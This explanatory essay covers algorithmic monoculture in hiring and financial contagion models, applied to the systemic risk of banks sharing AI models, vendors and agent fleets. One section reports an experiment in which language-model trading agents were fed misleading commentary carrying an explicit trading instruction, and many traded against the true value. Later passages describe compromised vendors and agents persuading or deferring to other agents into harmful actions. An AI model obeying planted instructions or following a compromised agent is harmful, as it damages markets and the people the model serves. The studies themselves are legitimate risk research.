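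A second condition is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival has judged less accurately, since the rival is then more likely to have left a good candidate behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when both conditions hold, for any level of recruiter skill there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would do better without it. This paradox requires the algorithm's advantage to be small. If each wrongly ordered pair made a ranking by the algorithm 2.5 times less likely, each firm in the example would get 63.5 points by sharing the algorithm, and the paradox would disappear.

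The conditions always hold in the Mallows model with two firms, but not in every model of how evaluators err. In the Plackett-Luce model, a common alternative, sharing a ranking makes no difference, so firms should use the best one. With 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, a firm can do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using its own equally accurate one.

The losses in the paper's numerical examples are small. In an example with three candidates, the loss is about 4 percent. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The paper also shows that losses can be large in principle. If some candidates cost more than they produce, a shared ranking can turn an overall gain into a loss. Small losses pose a different problem, because they could persist for years without a visible failure to draw attention to them.

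### Who gains and who loses in a large job market

With many employers, the firms' losses can be larger, but some applicants benefit. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which each applicant has a true value that employers can only estimate. All employers share one estimate under monoculture, while under polyculture each makes its own, with independent errors. An employer makes offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that fills every job.

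The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work under monoculture and polyculture. Under monoculture, an applicant gets a job if the single estimate is above the cutoff. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only the highest of many estimates to be above the cutoff, so the cutoff has to be higher.

One of the paper's simulations has 1,000 applicants for 500 jobs. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Under monoculture, an applicant's chance of a job then equals their true value, so someone better than 80 percent of the field has an 80 percent chance and someone better than 30 percent has a 30 percent chance. With a very large number of independent employers, the stronger applicant would be almost certain to find work and the weaker one would have almost no chance. The average value of those hired is 0.67 under monoculture,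 against 0.75 if employers could pick the best half exactly.

Polyculture gets close to that ideal even though every employer judges as badly as before, because a strong applicant with many independent chances to make a good impression will almost certainly make one somewhere. This holds only if very large errors are rare enough. If they are common, the highest estimate is a poor guide to an applicant's quality, and hiring under polyculture comes close to a lottery as the number of employers grows, according to later work by the same two researchers.

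Applicants who get jobs are better off under monoculture. Employers share the same estimate of each applicant, so anyone who gets one offer gets offers from all of them and can take their first choice. An applicant better than 80 percent of the field therefore has an 80 percent chance of getting the job they want most and a 20 percent chance of getting nothing. If very many employers judged independently, the same person would almost certainly get a job, but would have only about a 30 percent chance of getting their favourite. Cautious applicants would therefore prefer polyculture, though those more willing to risk unemployment might not.

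Extra applications also raise an applicant's chances only under polyculture, where each brings another independent estimate. Peng and Garg note that US students who sent 15 or more college applications in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Polyculture can therefore favour people who can afford more applications.

### The defence of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan draw on both models in their defence of shared algorithms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several colleagues have developed the best-known objection, that anyone the shared algorithm rejects will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that rejection by one firm does not imply rejection by the next. If firms hire in turn from the same ranked list, the runner-up at the first firm gets the second firm's job. When the number of jobs is fixed, monoculture changes who is left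 out but not how many people are.

Critics also worry that monoculture could exclude a whole social group, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than many algorithms are to all share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that polyculture can exclude people even if the algorithms don't share a bias. With 90 firms and 100 candidates, someone could be second on every firm's list and still get no job if each firm's first choice is a different person. If nothing is known about the algorithms, every group of ten is equally likely to be left out under either system. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still might.

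A shared algorithm might also leave out the same people year after year, though any decent algorithm changes its ranking as people gain experience. Polyculture does not guarantee turnover. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B remains unemployed.

The second set of objections concerns applicants' ability to influence their own results. A single score might leave them no way to improve their prospects, or it might give them one obvious target for tricks that raise the score without raising their ability. Hedden and Raghavan think sharing an algorithm could either worsen or ease these problems. A good shared algorithm would take account of new qualifications, and an applicant under polyculture can still focus on fooling one firm. Averaging many algorithms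 into one would make such tricks less effective, because a trick that works on one of them would barely change the average.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously, because independent evaluators collectively know more than one evaluator does. They reply that real evaluators are far from independent, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms learn from overlapping data, and that firms would seek out new information if it gave them an advantage. They also cite a result that, when firms can choose their own methods, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice the actual one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight limit of the same kind for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. A limit of two rules out total collapse, but firms could still lose half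 of what they could have had. Hedden and Raghavan say that the loss can be much smaller outside unusual cases.

Their last reply on this point is that one algorithm can combine many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared separate evaluations, one ordinary shared evaluation, and a shared average of all the separate ones. The average produced the best hires, followed closely by the separate evaluations, and the ordinary shared evaluation produced the worst. They concede that the average may be impractical because someone still has to produce all the separate evaluations.

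The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that monoculture may stop people from discovering good options. Suppose everyone picks whichever of two options has the better record. If the better option has an unlucky start, nobody tries it again or learns that it is better. Several groups with separate records have several chances to avoid this mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that such groups are more likely to identify the better option over a long enough period. In hiring, firms have to go further down the list when others have taken their favourites, so they try more people. In a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring, separate evaluations did better than an ordinary shared one, but pooling all the initial information produced better hires than either. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix also deliberately try options that look second best.

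### Where one failure affects the next

This defence is persuasive about hiring, but much of it depends on firms competing for the same candidates. When one firm hires a candidate, the others have to choose someone else, which makes their decisions more different. A financial crisis lacks this effect. In a fire sale, any number of banks can sell on the same day, and one bank's sale pushes others to sell too. Similarly, when one bank wrongly blocks a company's wage payments, no other bank becomes more likely to let them through.

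Hedden and Raghavan's models cover many rounds of decisions, but a candidate's ability stays the same whatever the firms decide. No firm goes bankrupt, and no mistake makes the next one more likely. Hedden and Raghavan limit their claim accordingly, leaving medicine and criminal justice to later work. They also accept that monoculture would exclude more people where several institutions can choose the same person, as when every film award jury honours the same actor. They expect competition to weaken this effect, because audiences would not watch a series of identical ceremonies.

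Competition may be less effective at making AI models choose differently from one another than at making people do so. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and three colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the payoffs rewarded them for differing, while human players in the same games learned to differ. The paper itself examines a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to AI agents' choices. Those choices were extremely concentrated on the first day, but whether they stayed that way depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part.

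Retraining can add a slower kind of feedback, because trading models may learn from prices that their own trades have moved. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary crowded trading, in which, according to standard theory, systemic risk falls as soon as traders' signals become less alike. A trading model that has already learned from distorted prices may not recover so quickly.

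Economists disagree about whether more shared AI always means more risk. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) presents a model in which the effect is helpful in some market regimes and harmful in others, and contrasts it with two models in which risk only rises as more AI is shared. The paper adds that its data concern average outcomes, while the other two models concern rare, extreme ones, so the evidence does not yet settle the disagreement.

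### Traders who read the same commentary

In a simulated market, the same similarity between models helped in one setting and did damage in another. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between price and true value. It separated each model's trades into the part that responded to the gap and a remainder. For example, if a share worth $120 sells for $100, part of a buy order reflects the $20 gap, and the remainder might reflect a recent trend.

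The remainders were more alike among more capable models. Average capability explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation in similarity among the 21 pairs of models, depending on which general capability test the researchers used. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Because the remainders were similar, averaging any number of models could remove only about half the variance of a single model's remainder. The remainder is not necessarily an error, since two models may both react sensibly to the same analyst's opinion.

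In the second experiment, AI agents traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120, then fell to 90. Each market used one of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, and the agents received a noisy signal of the true value. The price stayed closer to the true value as agents replaced random traders. In markets with only AI agents, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, and it was lowest for the model that traded most aggressively on gaps between the price and the signal. The agents' similarity helped because they were all reacting to the same sound information.

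The researchers then showed every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 percent. When the true value jumped to 120 and the price was still near 100, an agent that believed the commentary would sell instead of buying. The more agents there were, the further the price moved from the true value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only random traders. Every order from the agents moved the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but with the misleading commentary only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders, 54 percent of Haiku's and 68 percent of Gemini's did.

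The random traders could not read the false commentary, so it could not mislead them. The experiment therefore shows that false information can turn helpful agents into harmful ones, but not that they would do worse than human investors who read the same news. The commentary also included an explicit instruction to trade on the lower value, which made it cruder than most real rumours. The researchers ran each condition only five times in the ordinary market and three times with the false commentary. No market mixed models from different companies, so these runs cannot show whether a mixture would have resisted the commentary better. The 21 pairs in the first experiment came from just seven models, although the paper's list of them has eight.

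### When people adopt the models' errors

In that market the agents' mistakes moved prices directly. Where AI only gives advice, a shared error does harm only if people act on it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found highly correlated errors in three models' forecasts, also looked for signs that people had adopted those errors. It used human forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events.

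Those volunteers would have lost accuracy by deferring to the models. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The combined human forecast scored 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. A forecaster who always said 50 percent would score 0.25. On average, the models overestimated the chance that an event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points.

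To test whether the models had influenced human forecasters, the study used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. It compared the last human forecast before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when new information arrives. After the study adjusted for this, a 10-point gap between the models and the earlier human forecast was associated with a shift of only about 0.2 points towards the models' answers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

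The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to test for it properly. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and have little reason to copy a less accurate source. Many of the later forecasts probably date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, so they provide little evidence about people who now consult AI every day.

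The models may have learned these mistakes from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters were too confident on much the same kinds of question as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology, both overestimated the chance of an event by 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but with so few subjects the change could be chance. If the models did learn these mistakes from human writing, an assessor who compares AI advice with human judgement should not assume that people avoid them. The risk from relying on AI would then be that people stop hearing from anyone who disagrees.

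## Modelling how failure spreads

If six banks screen for fraud with the same model and it fails, a seventh bank that does not use the model suffers only if it is connected to the others, for example by a loan or by holding the same securities. Economists have modelled such connections for more than 25 years, and researchers are now adapting the economists' models to AI. Whether the banks in a model survive or collapse can depend on which connections the modeller includes.

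### A small shortage in one of four regions

In *Financial Contagion*, Allen and Gale (2000) imagine four regions, A to D, whose banks hold two kinds of asset. The short-term asset is as good as cash. The long-term asset pays more if the bank waits but much less if it sells early. In normal times, two regions need more cash than average while the other two need less, so the banks insure one another by holding deposits across regions. A bank that runs short withdraws its deposits from a region that has cash to spare.

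This arrangement moves cash between regions but does not create any. Allen and Gale then add an unexpected situation in which region A needs slightly more cash than average and no other region has a surplus. Every bank would rather withdraw its deposits from other regions than sell long-term assets at a loss, so they all withdraw at once, the withdrawals cancel out, and region A gets no extra cash. If its banks cannot cover the shortage by selling a few long-term assets, they go bankrupt, and banks in other regions with deposits there lose money.

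How far the crisis spreads depends on which regions hold deposits in which others. Suppose A's deposits lose 40 percent of their value, and the banks of any other region can absorb a loss of 5. In a ring, where each region holds deposits in only one other, region D has 20 in A, loses 8 and fails. D's banks also have to sell their long-term assets cheaply, so they pass on an even larger loss, and all four regions fail. If every region holds deposits in every other, each needs only 10 in any one region. The three regions other than A then lose 4 each and survive. If A and B hold deposits only in each other, and C and D do the same, the crisis can reach B but not C or D.

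Allen and Gale gave the shortage a probability of zero beforehand, so the banks in their model had no reason to prepare for it. The model shows how a small shock can bring down a whole system, but not how often this happens. Allen and Gale also assume that everyone knows what is happening, which excludes crises that spread because people are unsure who is in trouble.

### Calculating who can pay

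Allen and Gale's four regions are almost identical, whereas real banks differ in size and in what they owe. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to calculate what each firm in a network pays when some cannot pay in full. A firm that can pay its debts does so. A firm that cannot hands over everything it has, in proportion to what it owes each creditor, and its owners get nothing:

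p_i = min(L_i, e_i + Σ_j π_ji p_j)

Here p_i is the total that firm i pays, L_i is what it owes, and e_i is the value of its assets outside the network. Each other firm j pays p_j in total, and π_ji is the share of j's debts owed to i.

Suppose bank A has assets of 60 and owes bank B 100. B has other assets of 20 and owes bank C 100. C has other assets of 30 and owes its depositors 100. A can pay only 60, so B has 80 and pays all of it to C. C then has 110, repays its depositors in full and survives with 10 left. A's shortfall of 40 has cost B's owners 20 and C's owners 20.

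Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm starts by assuming that every firm pays in full. It finds the firms that could not, recalculates, and repeats until no more firms fail. In the example, A fails in the first round because of its own losses, and B fails in the second only because A did. The rounds therefore distinguish firms that were insolvent from the start from those that failed through contagion.

In a chain like this, an assessor can work out the payments in order, from A to C. But real banks often owe money to each other, and then each payment depends on the others. Suppose instead that A has outside assets of only 20, and that B owes half of its 100 to A and half to C. The payments are consistent only if A pays 60 (its own 20 plus half of B's 80) and B pays 80 (its own 20 plus A's 60). Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions,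 there is only one.

That result assumes that a bank's failure destroys none of its assets. In practice, legal fees, delays and hurried sales use up part of them, and more than one outcome may then be consistent. Suppose two banks each have outside assets of 10 and owe each other 100. If both pay in full, each has 110 and can cover its debt. But if default destroys half of a failed bank's assets, it is also consistent for each to pay only 10. Each then has 20, cannot pay the 100 it owes, loses half of the 20 in default and pays the remaining 10.

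The two banks' accounts don't determine which outcome will occur. *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks* (2026) provides efficient methods for calculating the best and worst consistent outcomes when default is costly. An assessor who calculates only the best one could miss a collapse that can start without any new loss.

### Rare cascades that reach almost everyone

Supervisors seldom know every loan between banks. Gai and Kapadia (2010), in *Contagion in financial networks*, therefore studied networks with an arbitrary structure, using mathematics that physicists and sociologists had applied to other kinds of network. An earlier draft, *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008), sets out the conditions in which one default spreads. It assumes that a bank divides its lending equally among its borrowers and recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults. The default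 of a single borrower then ruins the bank if

[K − (1 − q)M] / I < 1/j

K is the bank's capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. I is its lending to other banks, j is the number of banks it has lent to, and M is its other assets, such as mortgages. The resale price of those other assets is q, which is 1 in normal times and lower in a fire sale.

Suppose a bank has capital of 3, holds mortgages worth 80 and has lent 20 to other banks. If it lent equally to five banks, each owes it 4, and one default wipes out its capital. If it lent equally to ten, each owes it 2, so it survives one default but not two.

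Extra links therefore make the first default less likely to bring down another bank. But once a cascade has started, a bank with many borrowers is more likely to have lent to two or more of the failed banks. Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile, because contagion is unlikely but can be extremely widespread when it occurs.

Whether a cascade continues depends on how many other banks each failure brings down on average. If the average is 0.8, each round of failures is smaller than the last, and one failure leads to about five in total, counting the first. If the average is above 1, the cascade can grow until it reaches much of the system. A small change in the banks' condition can push the average above 1. In the example, a 2 percent fall in the price of mortgages costs the bank 1.6 and leaves it with capital of 1.4. A single default among its ten borrowers, which it could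 have survived before, would now ruin it.

Financial failure spreads differently from disease in most epidemic models. In those models, an extra contact can only raise a person's risk of infection, but an extra borrower also reduces what a bank loses when any one borrower defaults. A bank is also more likely to fall to one default if another of its borrowers has already failed, whereas a person's chance of catching influenza from one neighbour does not depend on the health of the others.

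The way a system like this handled past shocks is a poor guide to how it will handle the next one. Two shocks that look identical beforehand can have very different results if they strike at different points in the network. Gai and Kapadia suggest that this is why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 should not have been taken as a reliable guide to its future resilience. The same caution applies to a group of AI services that has come through several outages without serious harm.

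The model is mechanical in that its banks cannot cut their lending, raise money or negotiate after the first default. Gai and Kapadia defend this by arguing that contagion moves too fast for banks to adjust. The model also assumes that creditors recover nothing. Gai and Kapadia defend this because nobody knows in the first days after a default how much creditors will get back or when. Their simulations also gave similar results without this assumption.

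### Small shocks and large ones

Allen and Gale's dense network was the safest of the three, but other economists had argued that dense links make a collapse more likely. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that both sides could be right, depending on the size of the shock. They compared networks in which every bank lends and borrows the same total amount, so that only the pattern of lending differs. When one bank suffers a loss, the critical size is

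ε* = n(a − v)

Each of the n banks normally earns a and owes v to depositors, staff and other outside creditors, who are paid before other banks. The threshold is therefore the spare cash of the whole system, n(a − v).

For example, suppose ten banks have lent one another large sums and each has spare cash of 5, which gives a threshold of 50. One bank loses 38 and, after using its own 5, is 33 short. If it owes money equally to the other nine, each loses about 3.7 and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes money to only one other, the first bank's creditor absorbs 5 of the loss and passes on 28, the next passes on 23, and six more banks fail before the loss is fully absorbed.

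If the loss is 60 instead, the bank is 55 short, and in the dense network each of the other nine loses more than 6. All ten banks fail, as they also would in the ring. The better arrangement is now two groups of five with very little lending between them. The five banks in the group that takes the loss all fail, but the other five survive. But outside creditors such as depositors lose 35, compared with 10 in the dense network, because the surviving group's spare cash no longer helps to pay them.

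A limit on how much one bank may lend to another encourages banks to spread their lending, and can therefore help with small shocks but backfire with large ones. Acemoglu and colleagues advise regulators to consider the size of shock they expect before setting such limits.

Several simultaneous losses have the same effect as one large loss. If p banks suffer a loss, the threshold for each falls to n(a − v)/p. This matters for banks that share an AI model. In the example, if a faulty model causes one bank to lose 12, the loss is far below the threshold of 50. If five banks each lose 12, the threshold is only 10, and the dense network that would have absorbed the single loss spreads all five.

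Acemoglu and colleagues also question the usual ways of identifying the most dangerous bank. Many studies use general measures of how central a bank is in its network, which suit systems where effects are proportional to the shock. Debts don't work this way, because a borrower pays in full until it runs out of money and then pays less. For large shocks, the paper proposes a "harmonic distance" from one bank to another. This is the average number of steps needed to reach the second bank from the first, when each step goes from a bank to one of its borrowers at random, favouring those that owe it more. Banks within a certain distance of the stricken bank fail, so the most dangerous bank is the one closest to all the others.

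### Why simulations of lending found little contagion

To find out whether real banking systems were prone to contagion, researchers at central banks used estimates of the loans between banks to simulate one bank's failure and count how many others would follow. Upper (2011) surveyed this work in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* and concluded that contagious defaults were unlikely but could destroy a large part of a banking system if they happened. An earlier version, *Using counterfactual simulations to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets* (2007), reached the same conclusion in almost the same words on 22 August 2007, as the financial crisis was beginning.

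Loans between banks were large enough to cause concern. At the end of 2006, the typical bank in five of eight developed countries had lent other banks more than its capital, and many European banks had lent more than five times their capital. Yet Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on such loans, though the collapse of the German bank Herstatt in 1974 came close to causing one. This may mean that failure does not spread easily through these loans, or that governments have always stepped in first. Almost three quarters of the 104 bank failures in one study he cites involved a bailout.

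The three-bank example helps explain the simulations' results. A's shortfall of 40 did not grow as it moved along the chain. B's capital absorbed half and C's absorbed the rest. When losses spread only through unpaid debt and default itself destroys no value, a network distributes losses without adding to them, and each bank's capital reduces the loss that reaches the next.

Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young generalised this argument in 2015 by deriving a limit on the probability of contagion that holds for any pattern of lending. A bank can pass on only the part of its loss that exceeds its capital, and usually only a fraction of that falls on other banks. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, capital of 5 and debts of 95, of which it owes 9.5 to other banks. Even if all its assets became worthless, other banks could lose no more than 9.5, so its failure could not directly bring down every bank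 in a group whose combined capital was more than 9.5.

The order in which creditors get paid can change this calculation considerably. If the bank loses 14.5 and all its creditors share the shortfall equally, other banks lose 0.95. If depositors are paid first, other banks lose the whole 9.5. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that Glasserman and Young's model has no such senior creditors, which in effect limits the size of the shocks it can represent. Upper, by contrast, warns that most of the simulations assumed that depositors are paid first without checking whether the law required it, which exaggerates contagion where it didn't.

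The simulations also assumed that a failing bank could sell its other assets at the value recorded in its accounts, which rules out fire sales. Hardly any of the simulated banks or governments reacted to events. Upper therefore thought the simulations might show whether contagion through loans was possible, and perhaps which banks could start it, but he considered them less suitable for stress tests or for comparing policies in a crisis.

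### Losses that spread through prices

In 2005, Rodrigo Cifuentes, Gianluigi Ferrucci and Hyun Song Shin modelled the missing channel, through which a fire sale by one bank can force others that hold the same assets to sell. In 2015, Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar built a model of this process that uses banks' balance sheets to measure how much each bank's sales would hurt the others.

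Losses can spread between two banks that have never lent each other anything, through the price of securities they both hold. A map of loans between banks would not show this connection. Suppose each bank holds 100 of the same securities, owes 90 and has capital of 10, and wants to keep its assets at ten times its capital. The first bank loses 2 on a bad investment, which leaves it with assets of 98 and capital of 8, so it must sell 18. If these sales lower the price by 0.9 percent, the second bank loses 0.9. It now has assets of 99.1 and capital of 9.1, so it must sell 8.1, which lowers the price again.

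In the example of banks A, B and C, suppose forced selling cuts the value of all their outside assets by 25 percent. A's assets fall from 60 to 45, so it pays B 45. B adds 15 of its own and pays C 60. With 22.5 of its own, C has 82.5 in total and can no longer repay its depositors, even though nobody owes more than before. The table shows how other assumptions about the same three banks change the result.

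| Assumption | A pays | B pays | C has, against debts of 100 | Does C survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses spread only through unpaid debts | 60 | 80 | 110 | Yes |
| Default also consumes 10 percent of a failed bank's assets | 54 | 66.6 | 96.6 | No |
| Creditors recover nothing from a failed bank | 0 | 0 | 30 | No |
| Forced selling cuts all outside assets by 25 percent | 45 | 60 | 82.5 | No |

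An assessor who models only unpaid debts would report that C is safe, and the arithmetic would be correct. The Federal Reserve's staff made a similar mistake in 2005, when their simulation of falling house prices included no lenders that could fail.

Adding a channel can mislead as well. The 25 percent price fall in the example is invented, and a modeller can bring down any bank by assuming a large enough fall. Reporting that C fails once asset values drop by more than about 9 percent is more informative, because other people can then judge whether such a fall is plausible. The choice of channel also affects the remedy. Limits on lending between banks would help with unpaid debts but, as Upper notes, would do little about the other channels. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open how the pattern of a network affects contagion through fire sales or withdrawals of funding by lenders.

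### A compromised AI vendor

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) combines an epidemic model with a model of losses between banks to study an attack on a company that supplies AI to banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software to combat financial crime. The study uses an artificial system of 60 vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 between banks. The largest vendor serves 194 of the banks.

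A simulation begins with one compromised vendor. Each day it has a 10 percent chance of compromising any other vendor that shares a customer with it, and an 18 percent chance of recovering. Until it recovers, the vendor can impair the work of the banks it serves. The model records each bank's impairment on a scale from 0 to 1. Once a bank's impairment reaches 0.4, banks with financial exposure to it suffer losses, and they fail if their losses exceed 94 percent of their capital. Most of the simulations cover about a month.

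| Starting point | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that fail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the most critical vendors | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| A vendor of medium importance | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| A minor vendor | 12 | 0 | $0 |

Losses grow faster than a vendor's importance. The top vendors score about three times as high as the middle group on Leytes's measure of criticality but cause about eight times the loss, because their customers include more of the largest banks. The average loss rises to about $3 trillion if two top vendors are compromised together, but stays close to zero if ten minor vendors are. Doubling the repair time raises the average loss from a top vendor to $2.3 trillion. When Leytes added 50 percent more lending links between banks, the threshold for the worst 5 percent of losses rose by 31 percent, which agrees with Acemoglu and colleagues'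 finding about large shocks.

These results describe an invented system, and Leytes warns against reading any of the numbers as forecasts. Several of them follow closely from the system's rules. The average vendor shares a bank with 41 of the other 59, so it would compromise about 23 others before recovering if none of them were already affected (0.10 × 41 / 0.18). Unsurprisingly, then, an attack on one top vendor reaches 43 vendors at its peak. The outbreak would tend to die out only if the daily chance of spreading were below about 0.4 percent. But sharing a customer does not by itself let one vendor infect another, and Leytes acknowledges that an attacker's movement between vendors would depend on shared code and login systems.

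The step from a damaged AI service to a financial loss is also an assumption. If a bank's impairment is 0.5, a creditor with $10 billion of exposure to it immediately loses $2.75 billion in the model, even though the impaired bank has not missed a payment. In reality, a bank whose fraud screen is down might pay in full but late, which would leave its creditor short of cash for a day or two with no lasting loss. Banks never recover in the algorithm, so they stay impaired even after the vendor has repaired its AI model.

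Fire sales are almost absent from the main results. Their only effect is that a bank fails when its losses reach 94 percent of its capital instead of 100 percent. Asset prices do not fall, so banks with similar holdings do not hurt one another. The model may exaggerate how easily an attack moves between vendors and how much creditors lose when a bank is impaired, while leaving out most of the channel that made banks A, B and C collapse in the example.

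Leytes also trained a program to identify the vendors most likely to set off a cascade. Given one vendor that would set off a cascade and one that would not, it ranks the first as riskier about 82 percent of the time. Leytes accepts that this figure is too favourable, because the same simulation system generated both the training data and the correct answers. The program has not been tested on a real incident.

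### Backups that concentrate errors

An AI failure can also spread through the arrangements meant to contain it. Gupta (2026), in *Contingent Exposure Routing for Financial AI*, considers institutions that use different models to make investment decisions. When some models go offline, their requests move automatically to the same backup model. Every institution still gets an answer, so monitoring would show nothing wrong, but many may now act on its mistakes.

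Suppose eight models each handle an equal share of the decisions and make independent errors of the same typical size. Gupta measures risk by the average squared movement in prices that these errors cause. With all eight working, the risk is 0.125 times what it would be if everyone used a single model. If four fail and all their users move to the same surviving model, that model handles five eighths of the decisions, and the risk rises to about 0.44. If the users spread evenly over the four surviving models, it rises only to 0.25.

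Gupta used 60 artificial networks of institutions to compare two ways of reassigning users after an outage. One gave the surviving models equal numbers of users. The other kept those numbers but also took into account which institutions' trades would move the same prices. When errors were independent, the second method lowered risk by a further 6.6 percent on average when one of six models failed and by 10.5 percent when two did. In a test with 1,024 recorded answers from four OpenAI models, the improvement was only 3.3 percent.

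If every model makes the same mistake, how users are reassigned makes no difference. Since highly capable models often share mistakes, the benefit may be smaller in practice than in the artificial networks. If one model is much better than the rest, sending everyone to it can be the safest choice. Still, an assessor who traces the banks' fallbacks should check how many of them lead to the same model.

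### Fleets of AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) examines AI agents, which take actions such as making payments as well as giving answers. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They adapt the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan that would be lost and the amount outstanding. For an agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the agent can affect, which they call its blast radius. An agent with a 0.1 percent daily chance of an error that costs $200 in each of 500 accounts has an expected cost of $100 a day.

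Nagaraj and Lee then consider a fleet of agents that use the same foundation model. Suppose each agent makes a $1,000 mistake on 1 percent of days. If the mistakes are independent, the average cost per agent on the worst 1 percent of days is about $44 in a fleet of 100 and about $13 in a fleet of 10,000. If all the mistakes come from faults in the shared model, the average is $1,000 regardless of the fleet's size. They prove a general version of this result, in which the shared model creates a minimum level of risk that adding agents cannot reduce.

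Agents can also pass problems to one another. As with banks, a fault or an attack can spread widely above a certain threshold. Dividing the fleet into separate groups, or using agents different enough that one attack does not work on all of them, can help contain the spread. Neither measure lowers the minimum risk that comes from sharing a model. Separating the agents' technical connections may also not be enough if a compromised agent can persuade others to do something harmful.

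If agents defer to one another, a model has to calculate their behaviour jointly, as with the banks that owed each other money. In a simple version, suppose 2 percent of agents would take a harmful action on their own, and deference adds half of the fleet's overall rate. The overall rate h must then satisfy h = 2 + 0.5h, which gives 4 percent. If deference adds 80 percent of the overall rate instead, h is 10 percent. Nagaraj and Lee note that if agents defer more under stress, they can start failing together even without a common fault.

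A shared model may also attract attackers. If an attack takes the same effort however many agents use the model, but the reward grows with the number of agents it reaches, a model used by more agents is a better target. Each firm has too little incentive to prevent such attacks, because part of the benefit of prevention goes to other firms.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and later correction cannot remove the shared risk, and that firms should limit their dependence on any one foundation model in advance. The mathematics supports this if its assumptions hold. Their proof that only prevention works against irreversible harm assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action, but a bank can stop a large payment by holding it for an hour while an employee checks it. They describe all their numbers as illustrative and have not worked out how to fit their model to real data. Limiting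 dependence on a shared model also has a drawback if the alternatives are less reliable.

### What carries over from finance

In contagion between banks, creditors divide the loss among themselves because a debt is a promise to pay a fixed sum. If a bank fails owing 40 more than it can pay, its creditors lose 40 between them, apart from any costs of default, so each loses less when there are more of them.

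Unlike losses on a debt, errors in an AI model's output are not divided among the recipients. If a faulty list of suspicious accounts goes to three banks instead of one, each bank receives the whole error. More links therefore do not provide the protection that they gave in Allen and Gale's dense network. However, one attentive employee can stop an error completely by noticing it, whereas a creditor cannot recover an unpaid debt that way.

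Banks also have capital, which absorbs a loss whatever its cause. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent. A firm can set aside money to compensate people its agents harm, but this does not prevent the harm or stop it from spreading. The closest substitutes are limits on what an agent may do, checks on its decisions, and working fallbacks, but each protects against only some kinds of failure.

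The distinction between small and large shocks applies better to AI when suppliers have limited spare capacity. Suppose customers can switch easily between ten suppliers, each of which handles 100 requests a minute and has room for 20 more. If one supplier fails and its customers spread evenly across the other nine, each receives about 11 extra requests a minute, which it can handle. If two fail, the same switching sends 25 extra requests a minute to each of the remaining eight and overloads them all.

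Before borrowing a result from finance, an assessor therefore needs to establish what passes along each link and what happens when it arrives, because networks with the same shape can behave quite differently. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the ring, which was fragile when banks owed each other money, is as stable as any other regular network if effects add up in proportion. Economists often model the supply of goods between industries this way.

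A developer can often withdraw a bad AI model and restore the previous version within hours, whereas a bank has no comparable way to undo a loss. But restoring the previous version does not reverse decisions the bad model has already made. A bank using the model can release a payment it wrongly blocked, but the person waiting for the money may have missed the rent. It can buy back securities it sold by mistake, though probably at a different price. It may never recover money it sent to a fraudster.

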